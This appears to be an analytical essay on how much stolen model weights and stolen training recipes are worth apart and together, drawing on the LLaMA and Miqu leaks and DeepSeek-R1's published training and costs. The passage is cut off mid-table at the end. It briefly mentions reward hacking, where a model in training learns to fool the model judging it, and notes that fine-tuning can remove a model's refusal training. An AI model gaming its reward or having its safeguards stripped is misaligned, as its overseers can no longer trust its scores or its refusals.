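# Stolen AI Model Weights and Stolen Training Know-How: What Each Is Worth Without the Other

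## What a thief could take, and what "worth more together" means

Training a frontier AI model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day, produces a very large file of numbers called weights. To produce it, the developer uses training methods and code, data, automated practice tasks, and staff who remember which experiments worked. A thief could go after the weights or this know-how. In 2024, RAND, the American policy research organisation, published a study of what it would take to protect the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the same framework to the know-how.

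How much a developer needs to guard both its model weights and its training know-how depends on what each is worth without the other. A developer that kept its know-how safe would have little to fear from the theft of its weights if they were nearly useless without that know-how, but protecting the know-how does not make up for losing the weights if they are worth a great deal by themselves.

### How a model is made

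Training has two stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model a huge collection of text that software has split into fragments called tokens. A large language model is trained on trillions of them, according to NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency. The model predicts the next token, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and the process repeats until the developer stops it. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language, programming and the world, but it only continues the text it is given. It may respond to a question with four more questions, as if it were continuing an exam paper.

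Post-training turns the base model into a useful assistant, reasoner or agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools). Developers usually combine several methods. In supervised training, they train the model on examples of good answers. They also collect preference data, records of which answers people or other models judged better, and train the model towards the better ones. The best-known way to do this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the developer fits a separate scoring model to human judgements, then rewards the main model for answers that score well. Developers also train the model in reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are tasks with an automatic or rubric-based score, such as repairing a broken program so that it passes a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

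A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that developers save during training. It can be a base model fresh from pretraining, a half-finished model, or the finished model that customers use.

Besides checkpoints, the developer ends up with a recipe, which is everything written down that someone would need to repeat a post-training run: the methods, settings, order of the stages, code, data specifications and data. The recipe includes preference data and RL environments, though a thief could easily take those and miss the rest. The developer's experienced staff also have tacit know-how, which is skill that documents do not fully convey. Much of it is knowledge of what doesn't work, such as which promising ideas failed and which harmless-looking settings ruin a run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a single training recipe can exist as code, as internal documents and as knowledge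 in its developers' heads, so a thief can copy the code, steal the documents or get somebody to talk.

RAND's term "algorithmic insight" differs slightly from "recipe". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define it as the novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems, including unwritten know-how and improvements to pretraining, post-training and the running of a finished model. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and anything already public, unless a company has packaged the public material into a proprietary implementation. Most of a recipe is therefore algorithmic insight, but its data are not. Insights vary widely in size. Some can be explained in a few sentences of conversation, while a complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. The researchers found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it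 is to steal.

### Running, adapting, building the next one

The simplest thing to do with a stolen model is to run it unchanged. Running any large model needs hardware, which the thief can own or rent from a cloud provider. NTIA says that developers who publish their model weights for anyone to download can neither recall the copies nor see what people do with them, and the same would be true of a stolen copy.

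Selling a stolen model may bring in less money than one would expect. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia could not profit from selling public access to one, because it lacks the chips and economies of scale to compete with OpenAI on price. Selling the file to another government might bring $100 million or more, but openly published models only a couple of months behind the frontier would lower that price too. Banerjee sees more value in stealing an unreleased model that its developer uses internally to speed up its own research. If such a model made AI research five times faster, the thief's laboratory would get the same help. The post is informal, and its figures are illustrations, not measurements. Still, its reasoning about price holds up, and it implies that most of the value of running a stolen model comes from private use.

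Adapting a model means changing its weights for a purpose its developer did not have in mind. The usual method is fine-tuning, a short round of further training on new data. NTIA also lists three methods that need no new data: quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision; pruning, which removes some of them; and merging several models. All of these typically take far less technical knowledge and computing power than training a model from scratch, and NTIA expected the gap to widen. The same techniques let a thief remove safeguards, the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. A thief with only the weights has to adapt them with published methods, but one who also has the developer's recipe can use the methods and practice tasks that the developer found to work on that very model.

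Building a successor is the hardest task for a thief, because the old model is at best a starting point or a research assistant. Banerjee thinks weights reveal the model's architecture (the arrangement of its computations) "but not much else" about how to make another. However, a developer that trained a model on its own internal documents would have put its trade secrets within reach of anyone who could prompt the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also note that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them, and researchers have tried to recover post-training data from the weights of an open model, OLMo 2. Banerjee adds that an attacker good enough to get the weights has probably taken many of the secrets as well.

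For this last use, know-how has an advantage that no single model has. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a frontier weight file gives its holder a capability that works immediately, without further research. An insight gives what they call a generative advantage, because its holder can apply a better training method to successive generations of models and adapt it to its own machines. This matters because methods improve fast. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. The paper's example is RLHF. A thief who had obtained its core techniques before anyone published them could have made every language model it trained afterwards much more usable.

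However, a stolen training recipe is valuable only to an actor with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to carry it out, though a thief without them could still sell it to someone better equipped or use it to close one particular gap. The value of an insight therefore varies more from thief to thief than the value of a weight file does. This is an argument from the nature of the two assets, not a measurement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explicitly do not try to quantify the effect of stealing any particular insight.

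### A definition of complements

Economists call two assets complements when they are worth more together than the sum of what each is worth alone. Write V for the value to a given thief, W for the weights and R for the recipe, and let a thief with neither have value zero. Then W and R are complements when

V(W and R) > V(W) + V(R),

and the size of the effect, the complementarity, is the difference between the two sides:

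C = V(W and R) − V(W) − V(R).

A convenient unit for V is months of lead, meaning how many months the theft takes off the developer's head start over the thief. The numbers below are invented, and the stolen weights are those of a finished model.

| Months of lead lost | Thief lacks the recipe | Thief has the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| **Thief lacks the weights** | 0 | 5 |
| **Thief has the weights** | 8 | 16 |

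The developer loses 8 months if only the weights are stolen and 5 if only the recipe is stolen. If these losses were independent, the loss from both would be 13 months. It is 16, so C = 16 − 8 − 5 = 3. The recipe is worth 5 months to a thief who starts with nothing and 8 to one who already has the weights (compare across the rows). The weights are worth 8 months to a thief who starts with nothing and 11 to one who already has the recipe (compare down the columns). The increase is 3 months in both cases.

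People often say that weights are useless without the recipe, which is a much stronger claim than that the two are complements. It would be true of a lock and its key, where both single-asset cells are zero and C equals the full 16. In the table above, a developer that loses the weights but protects the recipe still suffers half the loss it would suffer if both were stolen. Whether guarding the recipe can substitute for guarding the weights depends on how V(W) compares with V(W and R), which a positive C does not determine.

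The values in the table depend on the thief, and C can also be negative, in which case the two assets are substitutes. For example, a thief with a great deal of computing power could use the recipe to train a comparable model fairly soon. The stolen weights would then only save it some time, and the bottom right cell might hold 10 instead of 16, for a C of −3. The assets also overlap if the weights reveal much of the recipe, or if the stolen model is good enough at research to work out the recipe itself. A small criminal group with no engineers gets nothing from the recipe whether or not it holds the weights, so for that group C is zero.

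The table leaves out how likely each theft is and when the months are lost. Its cells assume that the theft has succeeded, but the likelihood of success depends on the protection around each asset, which RAND rates on separate five-step scales for weights and insights. Stolen weights do their damage at once and then become outdated as the frontier advances. Stolen methods pay off later, once the thief has trained something with them, and they last until the field overtakes them or someone else discovers them independently, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think may take weeks for some insights and years for others. Most of the loss counted after one month will therefore come from the weights, but after three years most of it may well come from the methods.

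### What the missing part costs to replace

Nobody can observe V directly. What one can sometimes observe is replacement cost, the money and time that a thief needs to rebuild or buy the asset it did not steal, and the two are connected. Take a thief who has the weights and could rebuild the recipe in T months at a price it can afford. After T months it stands where a thief with both assets stood on the first day, so lacking the recipe has cost it at most T months of lead:

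V(W) ≥ V(W and R) − T.

With the invented figures, 8 ≥ 16 − T, so the table is consistent only if rebuilding the recipe takes 8 months or more. If a competent team in a real case rebuilt it in 2 months, the weights alone would have to be worth at least 14 months, and the claim that they are of little use by themselves would be hard to defend. If rebuilding took years, the claim would survive. The same reasoning works for the recipe holder, with T as the time needed to train equivalent weights. The affordability clause matters more there, because few organisations have the computing power to pretrain a frontier model.

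### Finished models and base models

Whether the thief has to replace anything depends on which checkpoint it took. The weights of a finished checkpoint already reflect the supervised examples, the preference data and the hours of practice in RL environments, so the thief can get a working assistant without repeating any of that training. The recipe adds practically nothing for running the model as it is. It helps someone who holds a finished checkpoint to adapt the model further or train a successor.

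A base model has been through pretraining only. A thief who takes one has the part that takes the most computing power to replace, but must still do the post-training. Without a recipe, the thief must invent one, copy one from the open literature or pay experienced people to help. RAND's contrast between a file that works immediately and know-how that needs a capable holder fits finished weights much better than base weights. In invented numbers again, a stolen base model might be worth 3 months alone, the recipe 5 as before, and the two together 15, close to the 16 of the finished model because the thief can do the post-training itself. The complementarity rises from 3 to 7.

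So the claim that weights need the recipe can be nearly true of one checkpoint and nearly false of another from the same company, and arguments about theft go wrong when people apply evidence about one kind of checkpoint to the other. For example, an experiment in which good post-training greatly improves a base model shows that recipes are valuable, but not that a thief with the finished model would be missing much.

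### Few known thefts

Politicians have begun to ask AI companies about the theft of weights. On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley and his party's senior member on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to get their weights illegally, and for an account of their defences. The French version of Alper's Reuters story on the letters, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, reported that few cases of stolen weights are known. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly reported distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, by Chinese companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek. Letters to AI companies that Senator Banks's office (2026) published in April asked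 whether each company could secure "model weights and other sensitive insights" against Chinese attackers, which at least mentions weights and know-how together.

Khanna thinks China could instantly wipe out the American lead in AI by stealing one advanced model's weights. In the notation above, this makes V(W) equal to the whole lead and leaves nothing for the recipe to add. That is a strong claim, and too few thefts are known to test it.

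The silence is only weak evidence that nothing has happened. Banerjee argues that a government that stole a frontier model would have good reason to keep quiet, because publishing the model would harm the government diplomatically and the developer could prove where the model came from, for instance with a secret phrase it had trained the model to react to. Companies may also know of attempts they have not disclosed, which is presumably why Khanna asked.

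The evidence on what each asset is worth has to come from cases in which somebody ended up with one asset and not the others: weights that leaked or that a developer published, experiments, breaches at suppliers, and prosecutions of employees. These cases can overstate or understate what a thief would gain. A company that builds on openly published weights can hire in public, rent machines in its own name and ask the developer's engineers questions at conferences. A thief can't safely do any of this, so the company's success will overstate the value of stolen weights alone. A state intelligence service, on the other hand, may have more money and patience than anyone in the public cases, and may already hold part of the recipe, so it could gain more than they did.

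## Weights that leaked without a recipe: LLaMA and Miqu

Both Meta and the French AI company Mistral have lost control of a model's weights without losing the methods and data behind them. Both leaks seem to have come from people who had permission to hold the files, or someone close to them, rather than from a break-in. The main difference is that Meta's LLaMA was a set of base models, while the Mistral model, known as Miqu, was already a working assistant.

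### From LLaMA to Alpaca and Vicuna

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and granted access case by case to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, under a noncommercial licence. In early March a member of the forum 4chan posted a torrent of the files, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, which called it the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak. It sent takedown requests, but copies were already spreading. One person who redistributed the files wrote on GitHub that Meta had been sending download links to approved applicants, and guessed that thousands of people had obtained the model through a single viral post. In June two US senators complained to Meta that its vetting seemed to have been minimal, as Senator Josh Hawley's office (2023) reported.

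Hobbyists soon ran the smallest version on very modest machines. Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* reports a compressed copy producing one token every ten seconds on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and one every 26 seconds on a phone. These were still base models, which make poor assistants.

A Stanford team published a remedy, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), on 13 March. They started with 175 human-written pairs of instructions and answers, and prompted text-davinci-003, a commercial OpenAI model, to produce 52,000 more examples in the same style for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) on those examples, which took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $100. The team probably did not need the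 leak, since academics could apply to Meta for access. But they published their data and code, so anyone with the leaked file could do the same.

Five of the student authors compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written them. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. That is a striking result for $600, but the test covered only single questions and answers on everyday tasks such as writing emails, and the judges had helped build Alpaca. Taori and colleagues noted that Alpaca made up facts more often than the OpenAI model did, for example giving Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. They later took the public demo offline, citing the hosting cost and the weakness of their content filters.

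LMSYS, a team from several universities, published *Vicuna* on 30 March 2023. It improved on Alpaca's training code and replaced Alpaca's examples with about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a sharing website. Training the version with 13 billion parameters took a day on eight processors and cost around $300. The team had GPT-4 grade answers to 80 questions on a ten-point scale, and Vicuna scored 638 points in total, 92% of ChatGPT's 693. The announcement advertised "90%* ChatGPT Quality", with the asterisk pointing to a note that called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

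The caution was justified. In a separate comparison, the LLaMA base model, which had no chat training, scored 513 points to Vicuna's 694. A scale on which a base model gets about three quarters of the chatbot's score leaves little room to show large differences. Vicuna's own total also ranged from 638 to 704 depending on its opponent, although GPT-4 was grading the same answers each time. LMSYS added that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and mathematics, and that Vicuna was not good at reasoning or mathematics.

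The figures on computing power are more reliable. Pretraining the smallest LLaMA took Meta about 82,000 processor-hours, by LMSYS's count, and fine-tuning it into Alpaca took 24. Anyone with the weights therefore already had more than 99.9% of the computation that went into Alpaca. They still needed a set of good examples, which OpenAI's models supplied for a few hundred dollars.

### How much the copies had learned

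Claims like these led some people to think that companies with closed models would soon lose their advantage. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that idea in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained three base models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion, on between 300,000 and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Most of the data came from shared conversations like those used to train Vicuna, and the rest from a research dataset and public chat servers. They varied the base model and the amount of data separately to see which mattered.

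About 70 crowd workers first compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written which. They rated roughly 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The test left out programming, one of the areas where a weak model is easiest to expose, because the workers could not have checked the answers reliably.

The researchers then ran standard benchmarks of factual knowledge, exam questions and programming. On these the imitation models did no better than the base models they had started from, and sometimes did worse. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about the sort of thing Wikipedia covers, ChatGPT scored 31, and Gudibande and colleagues reported these scores for LLaMA:

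| Training data added to the base model | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

The broad mix lowered both scores. The narrow data raised the larger model's score by 7 points, closing most of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT. Copying one skill was thus fairly easy, at least when the training questions closely resembled the test, but copying ChatGPT as a whole was not.

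The models did learn ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the LLaMA base model also used a list 13% of the time, and the model trained on the most imitation data did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation model explained a technical point in the same well-organised format as ChatGPT but got all of it wrong. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge had trouble noticing errors in answers written this way, and GPT-4 had much the same weakness when used as a judge. This counts against the Vicuna evaluation in particular.

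The remaining gap came from the base model, which matters for the question of theft. Benchmark scores rose steadily with a larger base model but not with more imitation data. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly trains it to use knowledge it already has. LLaMA had less knowledge than ChatGPT, and a modest number of examples could not make up the difference.

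A thief who took a frontier developer's base model would not have this problem, because the thief would have the capable base model that the imitators lacked. Gudibande and colleagues thought that a group with an equally capable base model could easily copy another model's persona and behaviour without paying people to write the examples. Their pessimism about imitation is therefore, if anything, a reason to guard base weights more closely. However, they could not test imitation between equally capable base models, because no open model was as strong as OpenAI's. They also noted that ChatGPT might have seen some of the test questions in training, and that they had only trained models to reproduce ChatGPT's answers and had not tried reinforcement learning with ChatGPT as the judge.

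### Miqu

Around 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded a model, miqu-1-70b, to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. People soon suspected that it came from Mistral. Three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this in a post quoted by Dataconomy (2024) and VentureBeat. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" for leaking a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had built the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2 for a few selected customers.

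Mensch edited the model's description, commenting that the uploader "might consider attribution". He did not ask Hugging Face to remove the files.

Miqu's users had a working assistant immediately, whereas LLaMA's users first had to make a chatbot. The Miqu upload came with a short note, Hugging Face's *miqu 70b*, which gave the prompt format and settings, all the know-how users needed to run it. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, Miqu equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best openly published model, on most measures in the first community tests. On some, it beat Mistral Medium, which the company was still selling. These were quick tests that enthusiasts ran on the day they got the file.

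The leak did not include the original weights. The three files in miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* were quantized, and the largest was 48.8 gigabytes. At the usual 16 bits per weight, a model with 69 billion parameters takes up about 138 gigabytes. Ordinary fine-tuning tools expect the 16-bit format, so another user, 152334H, converted the largest file to it in *miqu-1-70b-sf*, but the conversion could not restore the precision lost in quantization. Given the same prompt, the converted model and the quantized file produced the same opening words but diverged before the end of the first sentence. This test is weak evidence about quality because it used only one prompt and ran the two versions in different programs. Nobody outside Mistral could properly measure the loss from quantization without the original weights.

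The converted copy was good enough to build on. Hugging Face's page for it lists 25 fine-tuned versions and 50 merges, even though 152334H had attached a licence forbidding merges. One of them, wolfram's *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, makes a bigger model by stacking overlapping blocks of Miqu's own layers, which requires no training. Its maker joked that nobody should use leaked weights, then argued that nobody can hold copyright in weights that a machine produced. A company would want a firmer legal basis than that, but a criminal or a foreign intelligence service would not care.

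Outsiders who fine-tuned Miqu did not always improve it. ShinojiResearch's *Senku-70B-Full*, fine-tuned on a public dataset, averaged 75.44 on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six standard tests, while the untouched conversion of Miqu averaged 76.59. Senku scored nearly four points higher on school mathematics but more than seven points lower on truthfulness. ShinojiResearch also reported that Senku was the first model with downloadable weights to beat GPT-4 on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding. But changing the prompt format alone moved Senku's mathematics score by six points, so small differences between these versions mean little.

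The leaked files did not show how Mistral had turned Llama 2 into Miqu. Anyone holding them could also get Llama 2 itself, which Meta had published for download. But they lacked the training data, the order of the training stages and any intermediate checkpoints, so they could not repeat the process on a newer base model. Mistral could, and Mensch said it had made good progress since. A thief in this position gets a working model that becomes outdated as newer ones are released.

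### What the two leaks say about theft in 2026

Alpaca's recipe for LLaMA took under two weeks and less than $600, but these figures don't measure what it would take to replace the missing recipe. In the previous section's bound, V(W) ≥ V(W and R) − T, T is the time needed to rebuild a recipe as good as the missing one, and Alpaca's was a cheap substitute made from another company's outputs. None of these evaluations compared Alpaca with a version of LLaMA that a leading laboratory had post-trained. Miqu needs no such estimate for plain use, because its holders had nothing to replace. Post-training can't be credited with the whole difference between the two cases, because Miqu had five to ten times as many parameters as the LLaMA models that Alpaca and Vicuna used, and came out ten months later.

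Both cases also differ from the theft that worries governments, because LLaMA was weaker than ChatGPT when it leaked and Mistral described Miqu as old. Few other such leaks are publicly known.

The lesson of Miqu should carry over fairly well to a stolen frontier model, because a finished checkpoint of any size includes the results of its post-training. A thief would need far more hardware than a hobbyist needs to run a 25-gigabyte file at home. To use the model as an agent, the thief would also have to write or steal the software that connects it to its tools, but neither the hardware nor the software requires the developer's training recipe.

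The lesson of Alpaca and Vicuna applies much less well to agents in 2026, which have to work through long tasks with tools. Gudibande and colleagues studied models of up to 13 billion parameters, trained only to reproduce another model's answers, and Alpaca's judges looked at single replies. Developers now put far more into post-training than anyone did in 2023, including long practice in RL environments, and companies that copy a rival's outputs do so on a much larger scale than Stanford did. If this training adds new abilities instead of just drawing out what the base model knows, a thief with only a base model lacks more than it would have in 2023. Heavier post-training also makes a finished checkpoint more valuable to steal. We can't use Miqu to measure how much post-training adds, because Mistral never published the version from before that stage.

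## DeepSeek-R1: what a recipe added to finished base weights

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published versions of its model from before and after post-training, which Mistral did not. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3 as both a base model, V3-Base, and a finished assistant. In January 2025 it released R1-Zero and R1, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The assistant and both reasoning models started from V3-Base's weights, so differences in the models' scores come from post-training. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) described the method when the reasoning models came out, and the version revised after peer review at *Nature* added long appendices on costs, data and failed experiments.

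### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Post-training usually starts with examples of good answers. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped them and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, because it thought human examples might limit the ways of reasoning the model could find. The training used questions whose answers a program can check: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 in logic.

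A short prompt tells the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between markers. For a maths question, a program compares the final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For a programming question, it runs the code against a set of tests. Answers that use the markers properly earn a second reward with the same weight. The quality of the reasoning doesn't affect the reward. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program can't easily tell whether a proof is right. It also decided against using another model as the judge, because over a long training run the model being trained tends to find answers that fool the judge, a problem known as reward hacking.

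The update rule is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek's own researchers had developed. For each question q, the model writes a group of G = 16 answers, and answer number i gets reward r_i. Its advantage is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and we ignore the reward for format, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method works only on questions the model already gets right some of the time, so it needs a fairly capable base model.

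In full, training adjusts the weights to maximise

J = average over questions of (1/G) Σ_i { min( ρ_i A_i , clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β D_i }.

Here ρ_i is the probability that the updated model gives to answer i, divided by the probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function limits this ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and taking the smaller of the two terms removes the incentive to push a good answer's probability beyond that range in one go. D_i measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β, which DeepSeek set to 0.001, sets the size of the penalty for this drift. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift but did not stop it.

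GRPO doesn't need the second network, usually about as large as the model itself, that the older standard method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses to predict rewards. In DeepSeek's comparison on a maths test, PPO did much worse than GRPO when one parameter was set to 0.95, the default in most open-source code, but nearly as well when it was set to 1.0. Anyone who didn't know this could easily have concluded that PPO was unsuitable.

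DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its own work, though nobody had given it examples of doing so. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both the scores and the length of the answers jumped.

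### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was good at reasoning, but it mixed English and Chinese within an answer, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore went back to V3-Base and built R1 in four stages.

DeepSeek first took correct, readable solutions from R1-Zero, had people and DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a more natural style, and fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand of them. It then ran reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, with an extra reward for staying in one language. Third, it fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 of these were correct solutions written by the second-stage model, and the rest covered writing, translation and other general tasks. Finally, it ran another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. Only the last 400 steps used rewards from models trained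 on preference and safety data, because longer training against those models led to reward hacking.

According to the appendix, the third stage fine-tuned V3-Base, not the model from the second stage. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, describes the third stage as fine-tuning the second-stage model instead. If the appendix is right, R1 benefited from the first round of reinforcement learning only through the text of those 600,000 solutions. A thief with V3-Base and a copy of that dataset could have skipped the first two stages.

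Guo and colleagues reported these scores, in which the AIME figure for V3-Base is the one from the start of R1-Zero's training:

| Test | V3-Base | V3 assistant | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition maths (%) | 15.6 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | – | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software (%) | – | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
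| MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions (%) | 87.1 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 90.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version (%) | 64.4 | 75.9 | 68.9 | 84.0 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions exactly (%) | 58.6 | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |

Scores on MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge, hardly changed, which fits Gudibande and colleagues' conclusion that knowledge comes from pretraining. Scores on competition maths improved greatly, and nearly all of that gain came from R1-Zero's simple recipe. R1's extra stages mattered more for programming and following instructions, at which R1-Zero was worse than the base model.

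The V3 assistant is an imperfect baseline for R1 because it already had part of the benefit of R1's training recipe. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), its post-training included distillation from an early model of the R1 series. V3-Base is the better baseline where its scores are available.

R1 roughly matched o1, the reasoning model OpenAI introduced in September 2024, which scored 79.2% on the same AIME and 2061 on Codeforces. Reworded questions from older tests may have leaked into the training data, but R1 also solved 11.3 of the 15 problems on the 2025 AIME, which came out after its training, compared with 12.0 for o1 and 3.3 for V3.

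The gain on real software repairs was small. DeepSeek said it had done little reinforcement learning on such work because checking it takes so long. R1 also could not use tools such as search engines. These results are therefore good evidence of what a recipe adds when a program can check answers quickly, but they are a poor guide to the agents that developers were training in 2026.

### What it cost

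Both reports count the hours of Nvidia H800 processors and price them at $2 an hour.

| Stage | Processor-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining V3-Base | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training the V3 assistant | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating supervised examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

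Turning V3-Base into R1, including the work on R1-Zero, took 147,000 processor-hours and cost $294,000, about 5% of what the base had cost. The two main runs took less than twelve days on 512 processors. Anyone who had the base therefore had about 95% of the computation that went into R1. The figure for Alpaca was above 99.9%, but Alpaca gained far less from its post-training.

These figures cover only the runs that worked. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data from its $5.6 million. The R1 total covers processor time but leaves out the trials on a 30-billion-parameter model that gave DeepSeek the confidence to scale up, and the wages of the people who checked and rewrote examples.

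DeepSeek also spent time on ideas that failed. Reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful improvement on AIME, because the models started repeating themselves as their answers got longer. DeepSeek tried to reward individual steps of reasoning, but found it hard to define a step or to judge whether one was correct. It also tried a search method modelled on that of the Go program AlphaGo, but a text has far too many possible continuations to search like a board game. Someone starting from V3-Base without knowing this could have lost months on any of these ideas. The cost of the failed attempts isn't public, and it may well have been more than $294,000.

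### How quickly others repeated it

DeepSeek published the weights of R1 and R1-Zero, the code for running them and a fairly detailed account of the training. It released less of what others would need to repeat the work. In the expanded paper, DeepSeek announces the release of the supervised and reinforcement learning data, but the text has "xxx" where the address should be. Reviewers received the data as an attachment. DeepSeek lists no training code.

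Others soon filled part of the gap. Hugging Face set up a project called Open-R1 to reproduce the whole pipeline in public, and researchers were using its set of 220,000 maths problems within weeks. In March 2025 Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, published a reproduction of the R1-Zero stage with all their code, data and weights. The researchers, from the Chinese AI company StepFun and Tsinghua University, collected 129,000 questions, mostly from public sources, and trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model from Alibaba. DeepSeek had run its own method on the same base, which allows a direct comparison:

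| Same 32-billion-parameter base | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's run | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 48.1 | 92.2 | 55.5 |

Hu and colleagues, an outside team, matched DeepSeek's result about two months after the paper came out, using their own data and a simpler method. They used PPO instead of GRPO, with the critical parameter at 1.0 and no penalty for drift. They stress that they needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, but this overstates the saving because each of their steps used 8,192 answers and each of DeepSeek's used 512. By the settings the two teams report, Hu's run took nearly 10 million answers and DeepSeek's about 5 million.

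Replacing the data took work. Hu and colleagues found that progress stalled quickly when they trained on a standard academic set of 7,500 maths problems, and that leaving out Chinese-language questions improved results. They also discarded questions that were too easy or impossible for a model, and returned to the hardest 13,000 at the end. They had to find this out by experiment, but it took only weeks. *SimpleRL-Zoo*, also published in March 2025, studied the same kind of training on other open base models.

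None of this reproduced R1, which had a base about twenty times larger and went through four stages of post-training. Open work at that scale came much later, in July 2026, when Tang, Cao and colleagues reported in *Ring-Zero* that they had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with a trillion parameters. They noted that most earlier studies had used small models for lack of computing power.

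Applying the published method unchanged at this scale gave poor results. The software that generates answers and the software that updates the weights calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and in very long answers these differences built up until training collapsed. Tang and colleagues corrected the ratio ρ to account for the mismatch. They also stopped partway, collected the model's shortest correct solutions, fine-tuned the original base on those and resumed reinforcement learning from there. They describe these changes as few and simple. By their own assessment, the resulting model was competitive with frontier models on seven mathematics benchmarks.

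The eighteen months between R1 and Ring-Zero don't measure how long it takes to rebuild the recipe, because companies may well have done the same thing earlier without publishing, and academics were mostly waiting for hardware. A thief with a frontier base would still face the same engineering problems, and the published recipe for a smaller model would not solve all of them.

Copying R1's answers was an easier option for anyone who only wanted its abilities. DeepSeek fine-tuned the same Qwen base on its 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning, and the model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, against 47.0% for the version it had trained by reinforcement learning. Once R1 was available for download, others could generate similar examples, so a thief with a base model and no recipe could use R1 as a teacher.

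### The same recipe on a weaker base

DeepSeek's two runs of the R1-Zero method, on V3-Base and on the smaller Qwen base, nearly fill the four cells of the table in the first section. Guo and colleagues do not report the Qwen base's score before training, so x stands for it here.

| AIME 2024 score | Without the recipe | With the recipe |
|---|---|---|
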